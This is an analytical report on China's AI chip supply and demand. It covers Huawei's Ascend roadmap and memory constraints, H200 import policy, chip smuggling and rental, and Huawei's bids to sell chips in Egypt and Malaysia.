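Huawei could also pair less memory with each unit of computing power. It would then need more logic silicon, and SMIC's logic production might limit its chip output instead of CXMT's memory production. In spring 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* that two more dedicated chip plants were due that year. More plants can increase wafer output, but they can't make SMIC's transistors much smaller.

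Export controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, and Epoch AI expects no Chinese substitute until after 2030. SMIC can print finer features with older machines by exposing each layer several times, but every extra pass slows production and raises costs. Epoch AI therefore expects SMIC to produce nothing denser than a 5-nanometre-class process this decade. SMIC's next process, N+4, fits about 20 percent more transistors into a given area than today's N+3. TSMC plans a 1.6-nanometre-class process by 2028 and a 1.4-nanometre-class one by 2029, which would keep its chips roughly twice as dense as SMIC's.

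Huawei nevertheless plans to double the computing power of its chips in each generation, from the 950 to the 960 in 2027 and the 970 in 2028. A process 20 percent denser can't provide that fourfold gain, so most of it has to come from larger dies or more dies per package. Without better designs or faster clock speeds, a 970 would need about 3.3 times as much silicon as a 950. Huawei would have a stronger chip to sell, but each wafer from SMIC would yield only slightly more computing power.

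Epoch AI also models an optimistic case for 2030, in which Chinese factories start 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30 percent of them for HBM, which is made of stacked DRAM. Other estimates put China's total DRAM capacity at 1.4 million wafers a month by then. In the optimistic case, China would make 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026, enough for Huawei to produce 12 million to 18 million H100e in 2030. That equals 12 to 18 percent of Nvidia's projected output for 2028.

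This case is much rougher than the projection to 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980. The chip has no published specifications, so Epoch AI also assumes that it doubles its predecessor's performance and carries 384 gigabytes of memory. Each would equal about four H100s, so Huawei would have to make between 3 million and 4.5 million of these chips. SMIC would need to supply enough dies, and the packaging companies would need to assemble them without too many failures. The bottom of the range is nearly 14 times Huawei's output in 2026 and about half of Nvidia's. If China made that much, it could export significant numbers of chips.

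### LogicFolding

LogicFolding is Huawei's plan for getting past SMIC's limits. It stacks one layer of logic on another and joins them through dense copper contacts. Some signals that would have crossed the chip on long wires can instead travel a short distance vertically, so the chip can run faster or use less power.

Huawei is trying the technique first on phone chips. It says its 2026 Kirin chip has 54 percent more transistors per unit of footprint than the previous one, and either uses 41 percent less power or runs at a 13 percent higher clock speed, depending on the settings. The first Ascend with LogicFolding, the 990, is due in 2030, and by 2031 Huawei hopes to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process.

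A large AI chip is much harder to fold than a phone chip. If 70 percent of phone dies work, about half of two-die stacks will work. At the same defect density, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies and about 1 percent of their two-die stacks would work. Huawei could raise the share of working stacks by testing dies before bonding them, but it would still throw away most of its large dies. Heat is another problem, since a phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts and an Ascend draws hundreds. But China has strong packaging companies, and US export controls don't cover most of the bonding machines.

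LogicFolding would help performance more than export volumes. Stacking fits more transistors in a given area of the package without shrinking them, so two layers still use about twice the wafer area of one. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack logic too, in its Feynman chip in 2028, using TSMC's much denser process.

### Two tests in autumn 2026

In September 2026, Huawei split the Ascend 960 into two parts and brought the training version forward by three quarters, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). Huawei had planned to ship systems built on the 960 in the fourth quarter of 2027, so the training chip could arrive near the start of that year. If the 960 doubles the 950's performance as planned, the computing power advantage of Nvidia's Rubin would fall from about 17 times to about nine.

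Releasing the 960 earlier does not increase the supply of HBM, though. Epoch AI assumes that each 950DT Huawei makes in 2026 carries 96 gigabytes of HBM. If the 960 has twice the computing power and at least twice that memory, a given supply of HBM yields no more computing power in 960s than in 950DTs. The two chips would also compete for HBM, because large-scale supply of the delayed 950DT was due to begin at about the same time.

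The news about memory was worse for Huawei. On 25 November, *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume, while Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming a source. In Epoch AI's model, Huawei receives enough Chinese HBM during 2026 for about 240,000 chips.

The model could still be right if CXMT or XMC makes the memory that Huawei sells under its own name, or if "volume" means the scale of the South Korean producers. Otherwise, Huawei may be relying more on smuggled memory than Epoch AI thought, and Chinese HBM production will start growing later than the model assumes. With a one-year delay, CXMT would be at 55,000 wafers a month at the end of 2028 instead of 100,000.

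### Demand inside China

DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). That is half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei has also raised the chip's price by 60 percent and told customers that component supply was tight, which suggests it has few chips to spare.

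The price rise also makes the 950DT less competitive abroad. If the chip cost $20,000 before, as Epoch AI assumes, it now costs $32,000 and provides only about 60 percent as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. At the old price, it would have matched the B300. Foreign buyers who can get a B300 probably wouldn't pay the new price, though Chinese buyers who can't get one might.

Government projects will add to demand. James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, describes a proposed network of AI data centers, with a target date of 2028, that would use Chinese-made chips for 80 percent of its hardware. Chinese chip production may not keep up with this demand.

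Forecasts of private spending are rising too. In the spring, Morgan Stanley expected China's AI chip market to reach about $67 billion in 2030, with Chinese companies meeting about 86 percent of demand, Tom's Hardware reported. By September its estimate for 2030 was 646 billion yuan, or more than $90 billion, though the two figures may not cover the same market. The research and brokerage firm Bernstein expects China's annual capital spending on AI to rise from about $81 billion in 2025 to $547 billion in 2030, or about 47 percent a year, according to Yicai Global's *China's AI Capex to Reach USD547 Billion by 2030* (9 December 2026).

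### Could there be a surplus by 2028?

Bernstein has also reportedly projected that China's supply of AI chips will exceed its demand by 2028. This projection is available only second-hand, without Bernstein's definitions of supply and demand, so it deserves less weight than Epoch AI's published model.

The Bernstein and Epoch AI forecasts need not conflict, because Epoch AI compares Huawei with Nvidia, while a surplus depends on Chinese supply and Chinese demand. At $20,000 per 950DT, Ascend chips with the computing power of a million H100s would cost about $40 billion. Morgan Stanley forecast in the spring that Chinese suppliers would sell about $21 billion of AI chips in 2026. Its forecast implies sales of about $58 billion in 2030, which would put 2028 sales between $35 billion and $40 billion. Huawei could therefore make 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia and still use up Chinese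 customers' entire budget for Chinese chips, even if those customers wanted far more computing power than they could afford. The forecasts may also differ because Bernstein expects more HBM than Epoch AI does or counts imports as supply.

A surplus looks more distant when measured in computing power. The table projects Chinese demand at three growth rates, assuming that demand in 2026 equalled Chinese output, about 1.1 million H100e. The shortage means that demand was actually larger, so this assumption favours an early surplus. The lowest rate is Bernstein's for spending, and the highest is the rate at which American computing power has grown, according to CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026).

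| Growth in Chinese demand | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 47% a year | 2.4 million H100e | 5.1 million H100e |
| Doubling each year | 4.4 million H100e | 17.6 million H100e |
| Tripling each year | 9.9 million H100e | 89 million H100e |

Domestic output of about 1.85 million H100e in 2028 would fall short of demand at all three growth rates. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, China would have a large surplus at the lowest rate, little or none if demand doubles each year, and a very large deficit if it triples. The lowest rate is probably too low, because each yuan buys more computing power as chips improve. A general surplus before 2029 therefore looks unlikely, and one in 2030 would require both a memory boom and fairly modest growth in demand.

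### What H200 imports could have changed

Imports could shift the balance faster than new factories. After President Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in December 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on 13 January 2026 that made licences possible. The next day Trump set a 25 percent import tariff on the chips. CNAS explains that each chip bound for China must first pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, so the government can collect the tariff when the chip enters the country. CNAS thinks this arrangement may be a way round the Constitution's ban on export taxes.

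The rule capped sales to China at half the number of each chip sold for use in the United States. CNAS estimated that Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s, 85 percent of them to American customers, which put the cap at 850,000. Including a comparable AMD chip raised the total to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s. CNAS expected China to make chips worth only 390,000 H200s in 2026, so imports at the cap would have more than tripled its supply. That production estimate now looks low. Epoch AI puts Huawei's production alone at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s, which have the same computing power as H200s but less memory. By Epoch AI's figure, imports at the cap would have nearly doubled China's supply.

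Washington required buyers to use the H200s inside China, but such sales could still have helped Huawei export chips. If ByteDance installed 100,000 H200s in China, it would need nearly 200,000 fewer Ascend 950s to get the same rated computing power, and Huawei could offer those Ascends abroad. However, ByteDance might want H200s for training and still buy Ascends for inference. During a shortage, most of the freed Ascends would also go to the next Chinese customer in the queue, so H200 sales would have brought a surplus closer but not created one immediately.

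CNAS shared McGuire's worry that American chips could let China export AI infrastructure, but only if the US relaxed export controls further, such as by allowing similar sales of Blackwell chips. CNAS also noted that the H200 uses the same scarce TSMC capacity as Blackwell. The January rule required sellers to certify that exports to China would not delay American orders, but it did not extend this protection to partner countries' orders. Sales to China could therefore have increased Chinese supply abroad while slowing American supply.

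Supporters of the sales expected the opposite effect on Huawei. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, written in July 2025 about Nvidia's weaker H20, sets out their reasoning. If Chinese developers can buy American chips, Huawei loses revenue and customers at home and is less able to expand abroad. Rhodium Group doubted this would work. It argued that Chinese companies would buy the American chips but, after three years of tightening controls, would keep investing in Huawei as insurance. If Washington relaxed its limits each time Chinese chips improved, Beijing would have one more reason to support domestic chipmakers.

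### What happened to the sales

Beijing had more influence than Washington over how many H200s reached China. In January, according to CNAS, Chinese customs authorities reportedly told agents that the chips could not enter the country, and officials told companies to buy them only when necessary. Nvidia restarted production in March, but the two governments' conflicting conditions on where buyers could use the chips held up shipments. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that by mid-July Washington had licensed more buyers, but deliveries were still negligible.

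ByteDance and Tencent received their first Nvidia H200 chips in August, after Beijing began to grant import licences case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, that meant keeping them in Hong Kong, which didn't have the electricity to run them. At the end of August, Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*).

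Sales then rose briefly. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). This was about 2 percent of Nvidia's reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 per chip, the sales would amount to 80,000 to 96,000 chips, or about a tenth of the cap.

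On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company would stop selling H200s in China (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Jensen Huang, who had stepped down on 12 November, returned as chief executive on 23 November. Nvidia's statement, as described in Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026), did not reverse the halt.

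Early in 2026, some forecasters expected legal H200 imports to provide more than half of the computing power China acquired that year, and Huawei about a quarter. But the licensed sales in Nvidia's third quarter came to roughly a tenth of Huawei's output for the year. US approval did not lead to the expected imports because Beijing was willing to leave Chinese companies short of chips to protect the market for domestic ones. Demand that H200s might have met went to Huawei, which had no chips to spare for export.

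### Smuggled and rented chips

Unofficial imports may have been much larger. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports, based on SemiAnalysis's data, that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That would power about 1.1 million H100s if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. Huawei's output for 2026 is smaller than that in H100-equivalents. In September, however, The Straits Times had described the smuggling of Nvidia's most advanced chips as modest.

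Trade statistics give the larger estimate some support. China records imports by where they were made, while Taiwan records exports by where it sends them. China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports shipping to China. Nanos and colleagues accept that some mismatch is normal and that the category includes ordinary servers. But they calculate an average price of $350,000 to $450,000 for the machines linked to Indonesia and Malaysia, which points to AI servers. They estimate that the trade visible in public statistics is at least about $11 billion in 2026.

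A US rule that took effect on 19 November could cut off part of this supply. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres now need a licence to provide "significant" computing power from advanced chips to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American-headquartered companies. If it works, Chinese companies will lose access to rented computing power and smuggled chips and will want more Ascend chips at home, which would delay a Chinese surplus. The licences could also slow American deliveries to countries that Washington wants as partners.

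### Exporting without a surplus

China can export AI chips before it has enough for itself. The Straits Times describes Huawei as leading a Beijing-backed campaign to sell Chinese AI technology abroad. Beijing could reserve part of Huawei's output for foreign projects, which would leave fewer chips for Chinese companies such as DeepSeek.

A tenth of China's projected output in 2028 would be about 185,000 H100e, equivalent to roughly 47,000 average Nvidia chips in 2026. That could equip several national AI centres, but it is less than a twentieth of the million or more chips in the American deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

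A surplus could also appear in one type of chip while others remain scarce. The 950PR needs no HBM, so Huawei could increase production of it without waiting for CXMT's HBM lines, if SMIC could make the dies. Foreign buyers might then be able to get chips for prefill but not for decode.

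## Has any country outside China bought Huawei's AI chips?

By 9 December 2026, no foreign buyer had completed a confirmed purchase of Huawei's Ascend chips. Malaysia has come closest. It is preparing one government AI system based on Chinese technology and another based on American technology, but no signed order for Ascend chips has become public. Egypt received a detailed bid from Huawei in summer 2026 but has not announced a winner.

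| Date | Country | What happened | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Malaysia | A deputy minister announced 3,000 Ascends, and her office withdrew the remarks | Announcement without a sale |
| 2025 | United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Thailand | Huawei offered small numbers of an older chip | Sales pitch |
| August 2026 | Egypt | Huawei offered 2,008 chips in a government tender | Bid |
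| September to December 2026 | Malaysia | The government considered the Ascend 910C, then planned separate Chinese and American systems | Plan without a known order |

Most public information about the two 2026 cases comes from Bloomberg, which relied on unnamed sources and, for Egypt, on documents from the bid. Many other outlets repeated Bloomberg's reports, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

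### Malaysia's announcement and the 2025 pitches

On 19 May 2025 Malaysia launched a programme for "sovereign" AI, meaning computing that a government controls at home. In a speech that her office soon retracted, the deputy communications minister said the programme would adapt models such as DeepSeek's for local use and run them on 3,000 Huawei chips. Lim (2025), in *The U.S. is targeting Huawei’s AI chips*, reported that Huawei said the government had not bought any of its Ascend AI chips. There is so far no sign that a contract ever existed.

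Malaysia distanced itself from the project after the White House raised concerns, according to The Next Web's *Huawei bid to build Egypt’s AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling*. Malaysia's investment ministry promised to comply with export-control laws but reaffirmed the country's "sovereign right" to make its own policies.

Huawei also approached possible customers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand that year. The Next Web says it offered buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia a couple of thousand processors, and only its second-best model, because it was making too few 910Cs. None of these approaches led to a completed sale.

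The shortage of 910Cs reflected Huawei's priorities as well as its factories' limits. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had made about 610,000 of them by the end of 2025, so 2,000 for a foreign customer would have been about 0.3 percent of the total. Huawei could have supplied that many if it had been willing to make Chinese customers wait. The Gulf states also had little reason to accept an older Ascend chip, since Washington had just announced deals that could bring them more than a million American chips.

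### The US warning against using Ascend chips

The week before the Malaysian speech, the US Commerce Department warned that using Ascend chips could breach American export controls, because Huawei had relied on American technology to design and make them. The department then revised its statement. According to Lim, the new version only alerted industry to the risks of using advanced Chinese processors, including Ascends, and no longer referred to the use of Huawei's chips "anywhere in the world".

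The change softened the public statement but did not remove the legal risk. Under the foreign direct product rule, a factory that uses American equipment breaks US law if it makes certain chips for Huawei without a licence. Another rule, General Prohibition 10, forbids people to buy, use or service an item if they know it is connected to a breach of the export rules. The published warning makes it harder for buyers to claim they didn't know.

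The argument is strongest for the 910C, because many of these chips contain dies that TSMC made for Huawei in breach of the rules. Huawei did not announce the Ascend 950 until September 2025, so the May warning could not have named it. But SMIC also uses American equipment, and Washington could apply the same reasoning to SMIC's chips.

The warning is more likely to deter a company than a government. A telecoms operator that also needs Nvidia chips, American software or dollar loans could lose far more than it would save by buying Ascends, while a security ministry with little American business has less to lose. Companies that comply with the warning may also face trouble in China, whose commerce ministry threatened legal action against any organisation or individual that helped carry out the US measures.

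Stan (2026) notes in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* that no government has publicly defied the US warning. So far, Washington has not had to decide how to punish a government that does. The absence of sales is therefore weak evidence that the warning works, since Huawei's lack of spare chips and the availability of better American ones could also explain it.

### Huawei's bid in Egypt

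Huawei's most detailed known offer was its response to an Egyptian government tender for data centres. They were for military, surveillance and other government uses, according to الاقتصادية's *هواوي" تعرض على مصر بناء مراكز ذكاء اصطناعي.. وواشنطن تتحرك*, an Arabic account of the bid. Huawei proposed 1,408 Ascend 950-series chips for a cloud to train AI models, and another 600 chips, either 950s or older 910Bs, for two inference clusters to run finished models. It proposed a 12-month schedule.

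The Next Web identifies the newer chip as the 950DT, the version with faster memory. At 64 chips to a rack, the training cloud would fill 22 racks, or about a sixth of a full Atlas 950 SuperPoD. Huawei was offering a chip it could not yet supply in volume, so an Egyptian buyer would have competed with Chinese customers for some of the first batches.

Huawei's partner in the bid was iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition and surveillance company. The United States put both companies on a trade blacklist in 2019. Their proposal included software to recognise vehicles and people and check them against a national population database. It also offered officials a "one screen panoramic view of the city". Some examples of video applications in the 102-page presentation carried the insignia of China's Ministry of Public Security.

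These applications may have been a bigger attraction than the chips. If all 2,008 were Ascend 950DTs, about 300 of Nvidia's B300s could do the same amount of 4-bit arithmetic. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, the B300s would cost about $12 million and the Ascends about $40 million. Matching the Ascends' memory bandwidth would take about 1,000 B300s, which would also cost about $40 million. So Huawei had no advantage on chip prices alone unless it offered a discount.

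Huawei could offer the surveillance software and the computing together, and it did not need an American export licence. Egypt is one of about 40 countries to which AI chip shipments have required US approval since 2023. This requirement gives Washington some influence over what Egypt builds, but it also makes a supplier outside the American licensing system more attractive, despite the warning about Ascend chips. It was unclear whether an American offer would come with limits on surveillance.

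When the Trump administration learned of the bid, the State Department asked Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft about forming a consortium to make a rival offer. Channel Insider's *Huawei Bids for Egypt AI Data Center as US Weighs Counteroffer* (2026) reported on 27 August that none of the three had confirmed it would take part. The department also pointed to its AI export programme, which had not yet produced a deal.

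### Egypt's Nvidia project

China's president, Xi Jinping, arrived in Cairo on 1 September. He and President Abdel Fattah al-Sisi agreed to "expand cooperation" on AI but signed no concrete deals, according to The Peninsula's *Egypt moves to build $1 bn AI data centre with Nvidia tech* (2026). The day after Xi left, Egypt's communications minister met an unnamed US consortium of data-centre developers. On 9 September the minister announced plans for a $1 billion, 200-megawatt AI data centre that would use Nvidia technology.

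*Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026) treats this as an American victory. But the announcement did not settle Huawei's tender, and no award had become public by early December. The builders are Vodafone Business, Elsewedy Electric and Cassava Technologies, which is Nvidia's main partner in Africa. None of them belongs to the group the State Department approached. Egypt could still buy a separate Huawei system for its security services.

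Huawei promised a much smaller system than the first phase of the Nvidia project, in a third of the time. The Nvidia phase would provide 20 megawatts over three years for $200 million. Huawei's 2,008 chips would draw less than 6 megawatts if each Ascend needed 2.8 kilowatts, twice the earlier allowance for an H100 and its share of the building.

The number of chips in the Nvidia project is uncertain. Its $200 million budget would buy at most 5,000 B300s at $40,000 each, and it must also cover at least some of the construction. Still, about 300 would be enough to match the raw computing power of Huawei's bid. Egypt has had an energy deficit for years, which could delay either project.

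Later in September, Egypt's communications ministry was preparing a memorandum of understanding with Nvidia on computing, skills and startups, according to *Egypt and NVIDIA Prepare AI Cooperation MoU Covering Compute, Skills and Startups* (Whitehead, 2026). A memorandum records an intention to cooperate and would not by itself commit Egypt to buying chips or rejecting Huawei's offer.

Lee argues that China's technology ties in the Middle East and North Africa are broader than they are deep. Chinese companies have made dozens of agreements in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates since 2018, many of them for surveillance and smart-city systems. The largest with a published value is a $206 million joint venture that the facial-recognition company SenseTime announced in 2022. Many contracts are secret, so larger ones may exist. These ties could help Huawei sell chips, since its Egyptian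 bid combined computing with the kind of surveillance software that Chinese companies already sell in the region.

### Malaysia reconsiders the 910C

In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei's chips for a sovereign AI project with a budget of 2 billion ringgit, about $494 million at the time. The state-linked company Telekom Malaysia manages the project, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*. The government was evaluating the 910C but had not signed anything or disclosed how many chips it might buy.

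Malaysia was considering a Huawei chip model that Washington had named in its warning. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has said that his country does not want to be merely a consumer of foreign technology. A person familiar with the government's discussions described the choice as purely commercial, according to Сизов (2026), in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*. That description also let Malaysia consider Huawei without presenting the choice as a challenge to Washington.

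Huawei had already installed the 910C in many large systems, while the 950DT was still in limited production. But the memory stockpile for the 910C was running out, so Malaysia might later have to expand its system with a newer chip that is programmed differently.

The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called Anwar in late October to ask for an American role in the project. According to 凤凰网's *马来西亚拟建两套主权AI系统* (2026), a Chinese account of a later Bloomberg report, he argued that Malaysia had allowed Huawei into its 5G network after choosing the Swedish company Ericsson, so it should make similar room for American companies in AI. Rubio proposed a group led by IBM that included Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business.

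On 18 November, President Trump and Anwar announced that they would cooperate on Malaysia's sovereign AI cloud. The United States said it intended to provide $50 million in financing, along with technical help and training, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Offers $50 Million to Support Malaysia's Sovereign AI Cloud Initiative* (2026). The financing is about a tenth of the project's budget. Washington also indicated that its limits on chip exports would not affect the American-backed system, which removed a possible source of delay.

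By 9 December Malaysia was preparing two separate systems, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia said to grant US request on AI project to counter China* (2026). Officials were unhappy with the American request but planned to accommodate it. They had originally designed a single platform for all government data, including classified information. They now had to work out how the two systems would operate together and what data each would hold. A supplier would have a much smaller role if its system handled only public services than if it stored classified information.

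Malaysia has therefore provisionally decided to use both US and Chinese technology. It has not publicly committed to the 910C or any other Ascend chip. The September evaluation suggests that the Chinese half could use Huawei's hardware, but the term "Chinese technology" does not specify which chips Malaysia will buy.

Malaysia has already benefited from the prospect of a Huawei sale. After Bloomberg reported the evaluation, the United States offered Malaysia financing, training and access to chips. Egypt also drew the US government's attention after Huawei's bid, although American companies had not historically treated it as an important market. Other governments could invite a Chinese bid mainly to get a better American one.

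The US response in Malaysia also suggests a limit to its warning. Rubio reportedly asked for equal treatment of American companies, and the US offered to help pay for one of the two systems. If the other uses Huawei's Ascend chips and Malaysia faces no penalty, other governments will have less reason to fear buying them.

### Discounts abroad and higher prices at home

Huawei is offering cheaper computing through "steep discounts" during a global memory shortage, according to Semafor's *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips despite US warnings* (2026). Those discounts seem at odds with the 60 percent rise in the 950DT's price in China.

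Both reports can be right because they concern different chips. Malaysia was considering the 910C, and the reported price increase applied to the 950DT. Semafor also does not specify whether the discount is relative to Huawei's usual price or to Nvidia's. A Huawei chip can become more expensive and still cost less than an American one, especially if the memory shortage raises prices for everyone.

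Huawei also has different reasons to sell in each market. Chinese companies have few alternatives and are competing for scarce Ascend chips, so Huawei can charge them more. A foreign government may be able to buy from Nvidia and may worry about American penalties, so Huawei has to give it a reason to take the risk. But a first foreign customer would help Huawei persuade others that it can deliver.

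Huawei or the Chinese government could easily afford such discounts on a small showcase project, but subsidising a large export business would cost much more. If a 950DT now costs about $32,000 in China, selling Egypt 2,008 chips at half that price would cost Huawei about $32 million in lost revenue, less than 0.3 percent of the $12 billion it expects from AI processors in 2026. The same discount on 88,000 chips would cost about $1.4 billion, or 12 percent of that revenue.

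### How much could a small share of Huawei's output supply?

The Egyptian bid is for 2,008 chips, about 0.13 percent of the 1.5 million that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. If they were all 950s, they would provide about 1,000 H100e, or somewhat less if Huawei used the older 910B for inference.

Suppose that Huawei exported 5 percent of its 2026 computing power:

| Quantity | Amount |
|---|---|
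| Huawei's estimated 2026 output | 880,000 H100e |
| Five percent of that output | 44,000 H100e |
| One project the size of Egypt's | about 1,000 H100e |
| Number of such projects | about 44 |
| Share of Nvidia's 2026 output | about 0.2% |

A government that wants a surveillance system or a small national cloud needs only a few thousand chips and a supplier willing to put its order ahead of others, so China could meet that need without matching American output. Huawei could equip dozens of government projects with almost no effect on Nvidia's share of the world market.

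Forty-four projects with 2,008 chips each would need about 88,000 Ascend 950s. If they all used the 950DT, they would take more than a quarter of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. One Egyptian project would take only about 1 percent of the number that DeepSeek wants, so Beijing could favour it without much disruption, but 44 projects would noticeably worsen the shortage in China.

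A Malaysian order could be larger than Egypt's. If Malaysia spent half of its 2 billion ringgit on 910Cs at an assumed $20,000 each, it could buy about 12,000. They would provide around 9,500 H100e, or about 1 percent of Huawei's 2026 computing power. The actual order could be much smaller, especially now that Malaysia plans to split the project between two systems.

The Next Web compares the Egyptian bid with the small early shipments to neglected markets that helped Huawei become the world's largest supplier of telecoms equipment. The comparison fits a first sale, but AI systems need more chips as demand grows and models change. Huawei can give one government priority for a few thousand Ascend chips. To keep many foreign customers supplied, it would have to keep diverting chips from Chinese companies or make many more.

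## How much AI cloud capacity do Chinese firms run abroad?

Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent sell cloud services on several continents, so a country can rent computing power from a Chinese company without buying Ascend chips. But no public evidence confirms that any Chinese company owns and runs a large cluster of AI chips outside China. The AI computing power that Chinese firms use abroad comes mostly from American chips that others own. Estimates of how much Chinese firms rent range from a few hundred thousand H100e to well over a million, and the best-documented use is training their own models.

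### Cloud regions and announced investments

A cloud region is an area where a company offers cloud services, usually from several data centres with separate power supplies. In September 2025 Alibaba said it had 29 regions, including those in China. The table is based on announcements by the companies and host governments, and its last column lists plans, which may have changed since.

| Company | In operation | Announced plans |
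|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud | Mexico (opened February 2025), a third data centre in Malaysia (July 2025), a second in Dubai (October 2025) | First data centres in Brazil, France and the Netherlands (September 2025) |
| Huawei Cloud | South Africa, Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Brazil, Chile, Mexico | $400 million in Saudi Arabia over five years (2023) |
| Tencent Cloud | Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil | $150 million for a first Middle Eastern region, in Saudi Arabia (2025) |
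| ByteDance | Leased data-centre space, notably in Malaysia | $2.1 billion for an AI hub in Malaysia (2024), $8.8 billion in Thailand over five years (February 2025), about $38 billion in Brazil (December 2025) |

Among Chinese firms, ByteDance plans to spend by far the most abroad, and much of that money is for TikTok, which needs storage and ordinary servers for its videos as well as AI accelerators.

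The number of regions is a poor measure of AI capacity, because a region can run entirely on general-purpose servers, and a company can open one by leasing a few rooms in another firm's building. If Alibaba had 200 accelerators in each of its 29 regions, it would have 5,800 in total, fewer than half as many as Tencent has rented under a single contract in Japan.

The investment sums are only slightly more informative. If Tencent spent all of its $150 million Saudi budget on Ascend 950DTs at $20,000 each, it would get 7,500 chips, equivalent to about 3,800 H100s. The real number would be far lower because much of the money would go to buildings, power equipment and ordinary servers.

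### Four ways to provide computing abroad

Who owns a site and whose chips are in it matter more than the number of cloud regions, because US law treats the possible combinations differently.

| Arrangement | US rules in December 2026 | Known scale |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-owned site with Chinese chips | Washington warns that using Ascend chips may breach its export controls | No confirmed large cluster |
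| Chinese-owned site with US chips | Advanced chips need a licence anywhere in the world | No confirmed large cluster |
| US chips rented from another company | Large rentals outside the United States need a licence, and those inside it do not | Probably hundreds of thousands of H100e or more |
| Remote service from data centres in China | US chip controls do not stop foreign customers from using it | Unknown |

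Chinese companies advertise complete systems based on Chinese chips. CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025) describes "AI in a box" packages from Alibaba and Huawei, meant for countries with little technical expertise. The packages are supposed to combine Huawei chips, Alibaba's cloud services and ready-trained models. But McGuire doubts that Beijing would send scarce chips to overseas data centres.

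Filling a Chinese-owned site with Nvidia's best chips would solve the supply problem, but it requires an American licence under the 2023 rules on companies headquartered in China. After the Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, it was unclear whether the requirement still applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, according to Wise in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*. Alibaba therefore needs a licence to install B300s in its own data centre in Dubai, even if the chips never enter China.

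Chinese firms could avoid this restriction by renting chips abroad. A Malaysian or Japanese company could lawfully import the chips and let a Chinese customer use them over the internet. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that American export law covers the export, re-export and in-country transfer of goods, software and technology. A chip in Malaysia does not move when a Chinese engineer logs in to use it. The bureau had held since 2009 that providing cloud computing was not in itself an export.

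A Chinese firm can also serve foreign customers from data centres at home. A developer in Kenya who uses a model running in China is using Chinese AI capacity, even if no Chinese firm has built anything in Kenya. This needs no overseas investment, but it uses computing power that is scarce in China. Distance also adds delay, and a government that requires its data to stay in the country can't use such a service for its records.

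### How much American computing power Chinese firms rent

In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). That is $80,000 a chip, about twice the assumed purchase price of the newer B300, but the fee presumably also covers electricity, networking and the building. A B200 is rated at about 2.3 H100s, so the contract provides about 34,000 H100 equivalents, compared with the roughly 1,000 that Huawei's bid in Egypt would provide.

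The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Chinese customers have reserved capacity there under contracts of five to seven years. At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries.

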